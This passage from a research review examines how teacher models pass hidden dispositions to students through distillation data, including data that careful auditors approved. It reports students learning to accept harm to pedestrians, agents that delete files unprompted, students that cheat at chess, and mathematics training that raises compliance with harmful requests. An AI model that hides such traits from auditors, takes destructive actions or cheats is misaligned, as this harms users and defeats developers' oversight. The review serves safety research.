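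The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral's Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, all with weights different from the teachers'. The main test was ManagerBench, in which a model runs some operation and must choose between its target and the safety of people. In one case, faster routes for a delivery fleet would halve delivery times but bring a 5 per cent chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Harm avoidance is the percentage of such cases in which the model declines the harmful option:

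| Teacher family | Student | Untrained | Untouched teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.1 | 51.5 |
| Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 26.6 | 30.8 | 44.3 |
| Mistral-Small | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 16.4 |
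| Mistral-Small | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 31.0 | 30.3 | 30.7 |

With the Qwen teachers, the students of the two altered versions differed by 27.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 23.5 for Granite. The teachers differed by 31.4 points, so these students picked up most of that difference by training on correct answers to exam questions. Tang and Yen repeated the training twice with new random seeds and got gaps of 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite. The first run gave the largest gap for both models, but the gap was large every time.

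Granite is the more informative case because its maker and tokeniser differ from the teacher's. The study has no teacher and student that share weights, so it doesn't measure how much larger the effect would be with shared weights.

None of the harm-accepting teacher's three students ended up significantly less harm-avoiding than before training. However, solutions from the unmodified Qwen teacher raised harm avoidance by 10 to 21 points, and those from the harm-accepting teacher mostly failed to produce that gain. A developer who compared a student only with its untrained self would see better exam results and no significant loss of caution. The harm-avoiding teacher's students also became more reluctant to accept damage that affected only property, so they had learned a general caution as well as concern for people.

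Transfer from the Mistral teachers was much weaker. The gap between the teachers themselves was 26.8 points, not far below that of the Qwen teachers, but it shrank to about 13.5 points in Qwen2.5-7B, 6.0 in Ministral and 0.3 in Granite. In Qwen2.5-7B, the student of the untouched teacher was less harm-avoiding than the student of the harm-accepting one, the reverse of the expected order. Ministral comes from the same company as these teachers, but it picked up less than Qwen2.5-7B did. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause. If the trait lay in plainly readable habits, any good student should learn it from any teacher that had it, so the Mistral results count somewhat against the simplest version of the readable view.

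The students showed no consistent order on two standard tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. These results are weak evidence about transfer between families, because the teachers themselves hardly differed on the tests. On one test, the harm-accepting version of Qwen3-32B complied with 5.5 per cent of the requests and the harm-avoiding version with 5.0 per cent.

A test of agents gave mixed support. The test pressures a model by making the permitted tool fail repeatedly while a harmful tool is available. Granite students of the harm-accepting teacher chose the harmful tool in 74.7 per cent of the cases in which they used any tool, compared with 68.1 per cent for students of the harm-avoiding teacher. For Qwen2.5-7B students, the figures were 30.6 and 25.5 per cent. But the Granite difference nearly disappears in most parts of the test if unfinished cases count as failures, and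 the two Qwen2.5-7B students differed more in how often they used any tool than in how often they chose the harmful one.

### Masking, rewriting and retraining

To find what carried the disposition, Tang and Yen located the divergence tokens, the about 2 per cent of positions where the two teachers would predict different next tokens. Tang and Yen then trained new students and excluded those positions from the loss. The students still read the tokens at those positions but were not trained to predict them.

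Masking these tokens reduced the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points in Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 in Granite. Masking the same number of random positions gave gaps of 27.1 and 26.1, respectively. The Granite result is convincing, but the Qwen2.5-7B result is less so because one ordinary training run with a different seed had produced a gap of 18.7 without any masking. A significant gap remained in both models, so reasoning evidently carries the trait in other ways too. In earlier experiments with number lists, masking such tokens had largely stopped the transfer.

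The divergence tokens are mostly ordinary words and formatting marks, and none of the forty most frequent for either teacher refers to harm or safety. But the words on which the teachers differ most match wording in their training sentences. The harm-accepting teacher stands out on "spread", "round" and "highlights", and its training endings include treating spread harm as lighter, rounding a risk down and highlighting a rival tool's risks. The harm-avoiding teacher stands out on "hold" and "alone", and its endings include holding a change and deciding on the harm alone. Some of the signal may therefore be vocabulary that the teachers picked up in training and carried into chemistry and physics. Someone who knew the 22 sentences could recognise it. It is less clear why a different model would become more tolerant of injuries after learning to write "spread" in certain places.

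The trait persisted after other models paraphrased the training text, which suggests that it didn't depend on the teacher's exact wording. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained student models rewrite all the responses, then trained every student on every version. In all nine combinations, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher remained more harm-avoiding than the student of the harm-accepting one. The gap was 22.2 points when Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the text for Granite, but only 3.7 when Ministral rewrote it for itself.

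The paraphrases stayed close to the originals, which limits what this shows. More than 90 per cent of the words at divergence positions still appeared somewhere in Qwen2.5-7B's version, and about two-thirds of those words were still divergence tokens there. The choice of rewriter also affected the student. The untouched teacher's original responses had raised harm avoidance in Qwen2.5-7B by about 10 points. When Ministral, the least cautious of the three models, rewrote those responses, harm avoidance fell 14.5 points below its level before training. When Granite rewrote them, harm avoidance rose by 18.6 points. A paraphrase by an ordinary model from another family could therefore shift a student more than some of the specially trained teachers did.

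Tang and Yen also tried to correct the students afterwards with 5,000 general safety pairs, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely than the worse. In Granite, harm avoidance rose to 72.5 per cent for the student of the untouched teacher and 65.5 per cent for the student of the harm-accepting teacher, which narrowed the gap between them from 16.6 to 7.0 points. Even the lower figure was far above that of any Granite student before correction. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gap narrowed only from 14.6 to 12.8 points. Pairs written in the style of ManagerBench did not close the gap either. Ordinary fine-tuning on safe responses lowered harm avoidance to below 8 per cent in all four students.

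Diluting the data worked better for these two students. Replacing half of the harm-accepting teacher's responses with the untouched teacher's made Qwen2.5-7B statistically indistinguishable from a student trained only on the untouched teacher's responses. For Granite, three-quarters of the responses had to be replaced.

### An agent that deletes files

The second study of whether a harmful habit crosses between families uses an agent's plans instead of worked solutions. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks where the right response was to delete something, such as a spam account. This teacher model then wrote 400 short plans for 60 kinds of task that required no deletion, such as recording test results or listing records. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched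 one of 25 patterns for words such as "remove", "purge" and "clean". This left 64, 245 and 127 plans in three repetitions.

The students then faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account with unusual login activity. They could delete, suspend, flag or investigate. When student and teacher were both Llama-3.1-8B, the student's first real action was destructive in 35.5 per cent of trials on average, compared with 1.2 per cent for the untrained model. When a Qwen2.5-7B student trained on the Llama teacher's plans, the rate was 25.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent for the untrained Qwen model.

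The rise of 9.3 points in Qwen is weak evidence that the habit crossed families. The three Qwen students scored 35.4, 3.6 and 37.4 per cent, so one of them became much less destructive than the untrained model. The study's control students were all Llama models, and they show that comparing a student with an untrained model can be misleading. One Llama student, whose teacher was trained on random harmless tasks and had no deletion habit, chose a destructive action first in 16.4 per cent of trials, 15.2 points more than the untrained model. Training on very short plans seems to teach a model to act at once, and the first action is sometimes deletion. The rise in Qwen could have the same cause.

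A smaller test gives stronger evidence that traits can cross between model families. The Llama teacher tended to use `chmod`, a command that changes who may use a file, before considering alternatives. It wrote plans for monitoring a computer, and the researchers removed any that mentioned the command. A Qwen student trained on the remaining plans chose `chmod` first in 45 per cent of file-permission tasks, compared with none for the untrained model. A Llama control student showed no change. However, the test had only 20 tasks and no Qwen control.

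The evidence within the Llama family is much stronger. Dang and colleagues built an environment in which the agent could look things up freely and its tool calls took effect. Students of the deleting teacher destroyed something in 33.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 6.4 per cent for the untrained model. The rate was 11.2 per cent for a control student, whose teacher had learned from the same 150 tasks in the same format, but with reversible actions in place of deletions. Comparing against this control removes most of the effect of style, and a large difference remains.

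### What a perfect classifier shows

Dang and colleagues also had a language model check the filtered plans for any hint of deletion. It removed only one of 1,200 plans, and students trained on the rest were no less destructive, so by this standard the habit was hidden. But a simple classifier that looked only at which words a plan contained, ignoring their order, distinguished the teacher's plans from the untrained model's without error.

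The two kinds of plan were easy to separate because they look very different. The teacher's plans averaged between 9 and 14 words, and the untrained model's averaged about 65. When asked to record the results of a load test, the teacher repeated the task and named one tool, while the untrained model wrote a numbered plan with two tool calls and a comment on its own efficiency. Anyone comparing a few examples side by side would see the difference, but the auditor missed it because it judged one plan at a time and looked for deletion.

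The experiment therefore shows that a trait can pass through data that a careful auditor has approved, but not that this data was indistinguishable from harmless data. Many reports of hidden transfer rely on this kind of audit.

But the control teachers wrote equally short plans, and their students stayed close to the untrained model once they could investigate before acting, so the classifier had not found what passed on the habit. Classifiers could also distinguish the deleting teacher's plans from those of the teacher trained on reversible actions, though less accurately. Given a random plan from each, they ranked the pair correctly 85 to 88 per cent of the time from phrasing and 73 to 78 per cent from the tools chosen. The deleting teacher's remaining plans used milder tools than the other teacher's, so a student that copied the deleting teacher's tool choices would have become more cautious.

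The filter may have supplied part of the signal. It removed 39 to 84 per cent of the teacher's plans and left only 22 to 52 of the 60 kinds of task, so the mix of remaining tasks reflected where the teacher had planned deletions. An auditor could approve every remaining plan without noticing which ones were missing. But most of the larger models' plans survived the filter, and those models still passed on the habit, so filtering cannot be the whole explanation.

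### Habits and shared associations

When a trait transfers between model families, its link to the text is not confined to one set of weights. The result for the Qwen3-32B solutions is strong enough to rule out the strictest form of the first view, that a student needs its teacher's weights to pick up anything the text does not express. This does not prove that a person could find the trait by reading the solutions. Pythia and OLMo passed on a few points of preference through bare numbers, so families share some associations that mean nothing to a human reader. Worked solutions in English offer many more places for such associations to act than lists of numbers do.

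The disposition in *Imprinting* is at least partly unstated in the second sense, because no sentence in the solutions expresses it but the writers' habits differ visibly. Tang and Yen's token counts show this difference even without the echoes of the training sentences. A full stop followed by a blank line appears about 32,000 times in the harm-accepting teacher's solutions and about 7,500 times in the harm-avoiding teacher's, although the two sets are similar in length. A program that counted these marks could almost certainly tell the sets apart. But nobody would infer from paragraph breaks that a writer accepts injuries to pedestrians, so some of what the students learned may still be unreadable in the third sense.

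A blind test would help settle this. Readers would receive several hundred solutions from each of the two teachers and guess which teacher accepts harm. If they guessed correctly without knowing the 22 sentences, the disposition would be a habit that people can recognize in the solutions. If a classifier could separate the two sets but no reader could tell which set came from the teacher that accepts harm, the trait would depend on associations shared by models but not by people.

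It is less clear what carries the deletion habit. Its transfer to Qwen is too uncertain to show that the same carrier works in both families. The effect that remains after the style controls comes from Llama students of a Llama teacher, so it could still depend on a signal tied to shared weights. Dang and colleagues accept that the habit may not be carried by any particular feature of the plans.

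Even visible habits are easy to spot only when you can compare a teacher's output with that of a similar model without the trait. The researchers could do this because they had plans and solutions from sibling teachers that answered the same questions without the trait. A developer who trains on another company's reasoning usually has traces from only one teacher and can't make that comparison.

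## Which tokens and directions carry a trait

Comparing two teachers' traces shows how they differ, but not which differences teach the trait. To find out, some researchers look for the tokens that matter in the training text, and others look for the change that training produces inside the student. Most of these experiments use number lists, not reasoning traces.

### Positions where teachers disagree

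Researchers find divergence tokens by giving two teachers the same text up to some point and recording each teacher's most likely next token. Tang and Yen count a position as a divergence if the teacher that wrote the text predicts the token that follows and the other teacher predicts a different one.

This invented example shows the probabilities that a cat-loving teacher and an owl-loving teacher assign to the next digit after "796, 689,". The last column shows the same model's probabilities under a neutral instruction.

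| Next digit | Cat-loving teacher | Owl-loving teacher | Neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 37% | 38% |
| 7 | 38% | 41% | 40% |
| Any other | 22% | 22% | 22% |

If the cat-loving teacher's first choice is 3 and the owl-loving teacher's is 7, the position is a divergence only when the cat-loving teacher writes 3. The token it writes must be its own first choice and differ from the owl-loving teacher's.

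Suppose two teachers, one that prefers cats and one that prefers owls, always write their most likely token. Where both would write the same token, it carries no information about the writer's preference. Only the tokens where they differ, called divergence tokens, can teach the student to prefer cats rather than owls. This would explain why Schrodi and colleagues removed most of the transfer through number lists by masking these tokens, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports.

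Real teachers usually sample their tokens, so a token can be evidence of which teacher wrote it even when both teachers rank it first. Suppose that at another position the cat-loving teacher gives the digit 5 a probability of 60 per cent and the owl-loving teacher gives it 45 per cent. Both rank 5 first, so it isn't a divergence token. But the cat-loving teacher is 1.33 times as likely to produce it, compared with only 1.08 times for the 3 in the table, so masking divergence tokens would leave the stronger evidence in the data.

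The same word can be a divergence token in one sentence and not in the next, so a list of suspicious words would not find these tokens. In Tang and Yen's worked solutions, "how" was a divergence token in 35 per cent of its occurrences in the harm-accepting teacher's text and in none in the harm-avoiding teacher's text.

As Blank and colleagues note, Schrodi and colleagues also traced the signal to the network's early layers. They found that changes as small as paraphrasing destroyed it. But the trait in Tang and Yen's solutions survived rewriting by other models, so prose may carry a trait in more ways than digits can.

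### Entangled tokens

An earlier explanation connects the numbers to the animal through the model's output vocabulary. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final internal vector by that token's output vector. The vocabulary has many more tokens than these vectors have dimensions, so the output vectors can't all be independent, and raising the score of "owl" also slightly raises the scores of some unrelated tokens, such as "087". Zur, Loftus and colleagues call this token entanglement in *It's Owl in the Numbers*. An owl-loving teacher would write "087" a little more often, and a student that learned to do the same would become more likely to say "owl".

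Token entanglement is unlikely to be the main cause of transfer. Schrodi and colleagues still observed transfer after they excluded entangled tokens from the training data. Blank and colleagues add that a student with a cat preference never outputs "cat" when prompted for its least favourite animal. If training simply raised the word's score, that answer should become more likely too.

The link also looks weaker in larger models. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, told models to love a particular number and measured how this changed their scores for 18 animals. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity between the output vectors of number and animal had an average correlation of 0.188 with the animal's score, compared with 0.108 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Two small Qwen3 models, which split numbers into separate digits, showed no positive relationship. These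 tests involved no training, so they are evidence about whether the tokens are linked but not about what a student learns. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that entanglement causes some, but not most, of the transfer through number lists.

### One direction inside the model

Unlike the one-step theorem, the steering-vector account covers teachers that get their trait from an instruction. Each layer of a model adds to a running vector of activations for every token. Blank and colleagues propose that the instruction acts like one fixed vector added to these activations. If so, the student can learn to add a similar vector without the instruction.

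They measured both vectors at the marker where the model's reply begins:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{cat instruction}, x) - h(\text{neutral}, x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral}, x) - h(\text{neutral}, x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a request to continue a list of numbers, $h$ is the untrained model's activation and $h_{\text{student}}$ is the trained student's. The first vector measures how the instruction changes the activation, and the second measures how training changes it. Their directions became more similar as training went on.

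A short calculation shows why digits could teach such a vector. Suppose that the teacher is the student with a small vector $v$ added to its final activation, and let $U$ be the table of output vectors. Training on the teacher's text pushes the student's activation, on average, by

$$g = U^\top(p_T - p_S) \approx U^\top C U v$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the two models' next-token probabilities and $C$ is the matrix that converts small changes in scores into changes in probabilities. The component of this push along $v$ is

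$$v^\top g \approx (Uv)^\top C\,(Uv) = \operatorname{Var}(Uv) \ge 0$$

The variance measures how unevenly $v$ changes the scores of the tokens the student might write. If $v$ favours some digits over others, learning to imitate those digits pushes the activation towards $v$, and $v$ also makes the model favour cats. Like the one-step theorem, the argument applies only when teacher and student have the same internal sensitivities, and only to a small first step.

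Blank and colleagues tested the account by adding and removing the vectors. When they added the student's vector to an untrained model, it named the trait animal significantly more often. When they reset a trained student's activity along that vector to the untrained model's level, more than half of the trait disappeared. They also removed the teacher's vector while keeping its instruction, and students trained on the numbers it wrote picked up almost none of the trait. Students did pick up the trait from a teacher that had the vector but no instruction.

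The account also predicts which traits will transfer. For each of 16 animals, the researchers added the teacher's vector to the untrained model and recorded how often it named the animal. They separately trained students on the teacher's numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B the two results correlated at 0.752, and the vectors also predicted transfer in Llama and OLMo. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the Qwen model's answers, and those preferences did not transfer in these experiments. The peacock vector worked well, but the preference appeared only after ten passes through the data instead of two.

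When Blank and colleagues steered a teacher with a random vector, its student's activations shifted in the same way, but the student's behaviour showed no recognisable new trait. Vectors for happiness or for talking like a pirate did change students' behaviour. A data set might therefore pass on many unnoticed changes, only some of which affect what the student does.

Transfer may require an adaptive optimiser simply because gradient sizes differ so much between weights. Blank and colleagues found that a small share of the adapter's weights had very large gradients, which dominated plain gradient descent and obscured the much weaker signal along the teacher's vector. Transfer returned when they scaled down the updates to the large-gradient weights.

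*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* disputes part of this account. In its experiments with Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, students of steered teachers imitated the steering vector, while students of instructed teachers did not, although they acquired the preference at least as strongly. The two studies used different vectors, which may explain some of the disagreement. Blank and colleagues measured the effect of the instruction itself while the model was continuing numbers. The other study made its vector from requests such as "Tell me about cats", and a model can represent the topic of cats differently from an instruction to love them. But an attempt in that study to learn a steering vector directly from the instructed teacher's numbers failed, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that one vector explains most of the transfer.

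The same study does support the idea that the numbers carry accidental features of a particular model. The researchers added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. If meaningful associations carried the trait, the noise should have weakened transfer, but it made transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out another ambiguity in animal preferences. If a teacher loves owls, its student may inherit that preference or only a tendency to think of owls. "Cat" is missing from the students' least favourite animals, which suggests that they inherit a real preference, but this evidence covers only cats.

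### Skills that one vector did not reproduce

*Beyond Owls* tests whether the steering account covers learned skills as well as simple changes, such as a vector that makes a model like cats. One skill is letter counting. The other, which no model could have seen before, is imitating a tiny neural network that the researchers built with random weights and that turns four whole numbers into four others. The teacher, a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters, needed 50,000 examples to learn this. It then wrote word lists and answers to everyday instructions, and a filter removed digits and words from the task.

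For comparison, the researchers trained a steering vector directly on labelled examples of each task. They added it at one layer, at the last token of the prompt. The table gives accuracy for letter counting, and for the random network it gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the correct outputs that the model's answers explain:

| Model | Counts of 0 to 10 | Counts of 11 to 15 | Network, whole-number inputs | Network, inputs halfway between |
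|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best steering vector | 48.8% | 0.0% | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Best subliminal student | 59.8% | 11.1% | 0.38 | 0.29 |

The untrained model scored 27.3 per cent on the smaller counts and 0.1 per cent on the larger ones, which the teacher had not seen in training. A simple linear formula reached an $R^2$ of 0.27 on the random network. The vector matched the student on familiar inputs but scored well below it on unfamiliar ones, so the student seems to have learned something more general than the vector could represent.

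The student's lead over the vector on ordinary letter counting is less decisive. The student that scored 59.8 per cent, like its teacher, used LoRA only on the attention layers, which *Beyond Owls* acknowledges is not standard practice. With LoRA on all linear layers, the student scored only 44.1 per cent, below the vector. A vector at one layer and one position is also a narrow version of the steering account, and Blank and colleagues do not say that it explains every case. They developed it for traits that come from an instruction, and no instruction in *Beyond Owls* reproduced either skill. The results on unfamiliar inputs are therefore the best reason to think that subliminal learning can involve more than one fixed vector.

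The student learned letter counting from the teacher's written answers alone, but to learn the random network it had to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens. A student trained only on the written text for the second task learned to reply with four whole numbers, but its $R^2$ was 0.00. Text may therefore strengthen an existing ability more easily than it teaches a new one. Neither result implies that skills transfer between model families, and a Nemotron model trained on the letter-counting teacher's answers scored 9.5 per cent, about the same as its control.

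Another experiment in the paper tested something closer to a disposition, which was cheating at chess. In an environment where a model can win only by cheating, the researchers optimised a steering vector that made a Qwen3.6 teacher with 27 billion parameters cheat in nearly every game. The teacher then wrote number lists, and three students learned to match its probabilities for the numbers. These students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the untrained model and at most 7.3 per cent for students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers. Each student played only 64 games, but all three tried to cheat in at least 50 per cent of them.

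This is strong evidence that a tendency to cheat can pass through data containing only numbers. One acquired through ordinary training may not pass as easily, because the researchers built this teacher's trait as a single vector, which should be the easiest kind of change for a student to pick up.

### Small gaps across a data set

The earlier example of a teacher that slightly overuses "then" showed how faint differences can add up over many traces. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure such differences with a "preference gap". For a prompt $p$ and a response $r$, the gap is

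$$G(p, r) = \log P(r \mid s_{\text{biased}}, p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(r \mid s_k^{\text{neutral}}, p)$$

where $s_{\text{biased}}$ is the instruction that gives the teacher its trait and the $s_k^{\text{neutral}}$ are $K$ neutral instructions. A positive gap means that the model finds the response more likely under the biased instruction.

In the invented table, a 3 from the cat-loving teacher has a gap of $\log(0.40/0.38)$, or about +0.051. The gap is −0.051 for a 7 and zero for any other digit. Since the teacher writes 3 slightly more often than 7, the average gap is about +0.001. If every position were like this one, a list of 30 digits would have an expected total of 0.03, with chance variation of about 0.25, so nobody could tell from one list which instruction the teacher had. Over 10,000 lists, the expected total is about 308 and the chance variation is only about 25.

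The average gap can't be negative for text that the biased teacher wrote, because it equals the average KL divergence between the teacher's distribution and the neutral ones. What matters is whether training turns these gaps into movement. Liu and colleagues write the student's movement along the trait direction after $T$ updates as

$$\delta c = \underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t \gamma_t G_t}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{N_T}_{\text{everything else}}$$

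Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, $G_t$ is the example's gap as the student scores it, and $\gamma_t \ge 0$ measures how easily the student's weights can move in that direction. If the signal is larger than the rest, the student drifts towards the trait. This follows from how the movement is divided into the signal and the rest, so the measurements have to show that the signal is larger.

They tested teachers that loved owls and teachers with a malicious instruction, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A single example's gap correlated only weakly with its effect on one training step (0.05 to 0.27). The researchers then sorted the examples by gap into ten groups and trained a student on each for 200 steps. A group's average gap correlated more strongly with its student's drift (0.77 to 0.85). Part of this increase comes from averaging, which removes noise even if nothing accumulates, and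 each correlation rests on only ten students. Still, the groups with larger gaps produced more drift, as the account predicts.

The drift often affected behaviour too. Number lists from the malicious teacher led the Qwen student to give misaligned answers 29.5 per cent of the time, compared with none for the untrained model. When a penalty kept the student from moving far along the trait direction, the figure fell to 6.4 per cent. This is better evidence than the correlations that drift causes misaligned answers. In Llama the same kind of data also produced drift, but fewer than 1 per cent of answers were misaligned, so measurable drift doesn't always change what a model does.

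Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, provide further evidence that small differences add up. When they increased the number of examples from a teacher given an "evil" instruction from 10,000 to 40,000, the share of unsafe answers from its students rose from 10.7 to 33.7 per cent, compared with 2.0 per cent for the control student. More data also made the inherited trait more specific. With 1,000 examples, preference for the teacher's favourite animal rose more than preference for any other animal in only 2 of 16 cases, and the student of a teacher that loved tigers might prefer lions. With 40,000 examples, the teacher's favourite animal gained most in 14 of the 16 cases. A developer who tests a small sample of a data set could therefore miss a trait that appears when a student trains on all of it,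 or mistake it for a related one.

But the gaps alone do not determine what transfers. Liu and colleagues had students from other model families score a teacher's lists, then trained those students on the quarter with the largest gaps. In five of six pairings for owls, these lists had larger average gaps than the lists used when teacher and student were the same model, yet transfer was weaker in all six. Several of these students first moved towards the trait and then away from it, as if the later examples no longer pushed in the same direction.

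### Hidden effects in ordinary data

The drift account borrows part of its mathematics from Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. Their log-linearity hypothesis is that a model's log-probabilities have a simple structure:

$$\log P(r \mid s, p) \approx \langle \psi(p, r), \phi(s) \rangle$$

The vector $\phi(s)$ represents the system prompt, and $\psi(p, r)$ represents the example. The owl instruction corresponds to the direction $\phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt. Nearly every example's vector points slightly along or against this direction, even if the example has nothing to do with owls. Training on many examples that point slightly along it should make the student behave as if it had received the instruction.

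Training data may carry a trait even if no biased teacher wrote it. Aden-Ali and colleagues took existing pairs of better and worse answers and selected those where a given instruction most increased a model's preference for the better answer. A student model trained on English pairs selected this way answered in Spanish. Students trained on other selections showed animal preferences or took on the persona of an evil ruler.

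These effects also crossed between model families, unlike most transfer through number lists. In notes on a lecture about this work, Syla and Li (2026) give a possible explanation, which assumes that different models represent examples in roughly the same way, so only the vector for the system prompt has to change during training. This assumption seems plausible for varied prose, where models learn similar associations, but much less plausible for number lists.

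*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* gives a related reason why number lists can identify an instruction. On average, no other system prompt predicts the teacher's text better than the one that produced it, so the search method mentioned earlier can work backwards from the numbers to a prompt. In 18 of 20 attempts, it found a prompt that named the right animal.

### What transfers to reasoning text

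Most of these accounts are compatible because they describe different parts of the process. Divergence tokens are places where the teachers' preferences are easy to see, a steering vector describes a change inside the student, and drift describes how such a change builds up over many examples. The main disagreements are about whether one vector is enough and how much of the signal is specific to one model.

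Of these accounts, the one based on divergence tokens has been tested most directly on reasoning. Masking those tokens in Tang and Yen's worked solutions narrowed the gap between students but did not close it. Blank and colleagues extended their vector tests to code and paraphrased text, Aden-Ali and colleagues used ordinary answers, and the main drift experiments used numbers. None of these experiments used long reasoning traces.

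Tang and Yen's results also limit how far the steering account can explain reasoning data. Their Granite student had a different architecture from its Qwen teacher, so it could not have acquired the teacher's vector through accidental features of shared weights. Training could still have shifted the student along its own direction for accepting harm, if the solutions contained associations that both models had learned. Researchers could test this by removing that direction from the trained Granite student and checking whether its caution returns.

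## Does well-meant reasoning data change dispositions?

Researchers gave most of the teachers described so far their traits. A developer who downloads reasoning data usually wants only a student that is better at mathematics, and the model that wrote the data had no unusual instructions. The data could still change how the student behaves on subjects the data never mentions. The student might take on dispositions the teacher happened to have, or the training might weaken the student's earlier safety training. A user who finds that the student now answers a request it refused before can't tell which of these happened.

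### Mathematics training and harmful requests

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, fine-tuned eight open models on about 7,400 word problems from GSM8K and the short worked solutions that come with them, so the training data included no traces from a teacher model. They then gave each model the 300 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, which cover ten subjects such as malware, fraud and physical harm. GPT-4.1 scored each reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and they counted a score of 3 or more as misaligned. This measures compliance with harmful requests, which is narrower than misalignment in general.

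The table gives the change in each model's misalignment rate, in percentage points, after training on the worked solutions and on three other data sets:

| Model | Worked solutions | Copying task | Long traces, cleaned | Long traces, made careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +8.7 | −2.2 | −5.7 | +22.2 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | +5.8 | −0.6 | −6.8 | +21.3 |
| Mistral-7B | +11.3 | +7.2 | +0.3 | +7.7 |
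| OLMo2-1B | +0.3 | −4.8 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −0.1 | −3.7 | −2.1 | +21.1 |
| Phi3.5-MoE | +0.7 | −5.3 | −0.7 | +5.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +14.2 | +13.3 | +29.2 | +36.0 |
| OLMoE-7x1B | −0.4 | −4.4 | −0.7 | +4.6 |

The worked solutions raised the rate by about five points on average. Four models account for almost all of the rise, and the other four changed by less than a point. So ordinary mathematics data can weaken a model's refusals, but often doesn't.

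The copying task keeps the stories from GSM8K and removes the mathematics. A problem about Natalia selling clips to her friends becomes the question of what she sold, and the model only has to repeat the word "clips". The average change was close to zero, so Yan and colleagues conclude that training on reasoning causes the rise. But the average includes large rises in Mistral and Mixtral, which come from the same company. Mixtral became almost as compliant after copying words as after training on mathematics. The comparison between the two data sets is more convincing, because all eight models were more misaligned after the worked solutions than after the copying task. But the copied answers are much shorter, so part of the gap may come from the models having less text to learn from.

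Reasoning steps aren't always necessary for the effect. Training on 401 bare calculations such as 4.8903 × 3.4272 raised Qwen3-4B's rate by 12.2 points, more than the worked solutions did. Across all eight models, though, they raised the rate by only about one point. Yan and colleagues found larger rises with harder problems, but their hardest data set was also by far the largest.

### Careless reasoning

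Yan and colleagues blame three habits they call effort-minimising patterns. In confirmatory reasoning, a model looks for support for its first idea without checking it. In heuristic reliance, it relies on a familiar shortcut. In instruction deviation, it does only part of what the user asked.

They found these habits by having GPT-4o-mini audit traces from Qwen3-4B and flag anything that could plausibly make a model less safe, which is a low bar. GPT-4o-mini reported misbehaviour with 85 per cent confidence in a trace where Qwen3-4B works out how far a cyclist travels, considers whether a rest stop affects the distance, and correctly decides that it doesn't.

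The editing experiment is better evidence. The researchers took longer, model-written traces for GSM8K problems and had GPT-4o-mini produce two versions, one with the habits removed and one with them added. Both kept the original final answers. The careless version produced more misalignment than the cleaned one in all but one of the eight models (OLMo2-1B), and the cleaned version reduced misalignment in five. A student can become more likely to help with fraud after training on sloppy reasoning about school mathematics. The sloppiness is visible in the text, which supports the view that students learn from readable habits.

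The careless traces are not well-meant data, though, because GPT-4o-mini had instructions to add misbehaviour to them. The comparison also leaves out the unedited traces, which are what a developer would use. The edited versions moved most models in opposite directions, so an ordinary teacher's traces could move a model in either direction.

Reasoning can also make a model comply with more harmful requests without any training. The Qwen3 models can be set to think before they answer, and all four sizes that Yan and colleagues tested complied with more harmful requests when thinking was on. In Qwen3-32B the rate rose from 7.6 to 23.1 per cent. When asked for a risky way to multiply money with GameStop shares, Qwen3-4B refused with thinking off, but with thinking on it began by working out what the user wanted and how leveraged trading works. A student that has learned to reason before answering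 may therefore comply more often, whatever its teacher was like.

### Shared neurons and attention heads

Yan and colleagues attribute the effect of thinking to attention heads, the parts of a model that draw information from earlier tokens. With thinking off, Qwen3-4B's prompt contains an empty pair of thinking tags, and certain heads attend to that empty space as the model starts its reply to a harmful request. With thinking on, they attend to the marker that opens the reply. Disabling these heads weakened the model's internal refusal signal more than disabling random heads. Mathematics training barely changed where the heads attended, so they may explain why thinking makes the model more compliant, but not the effect of the training.

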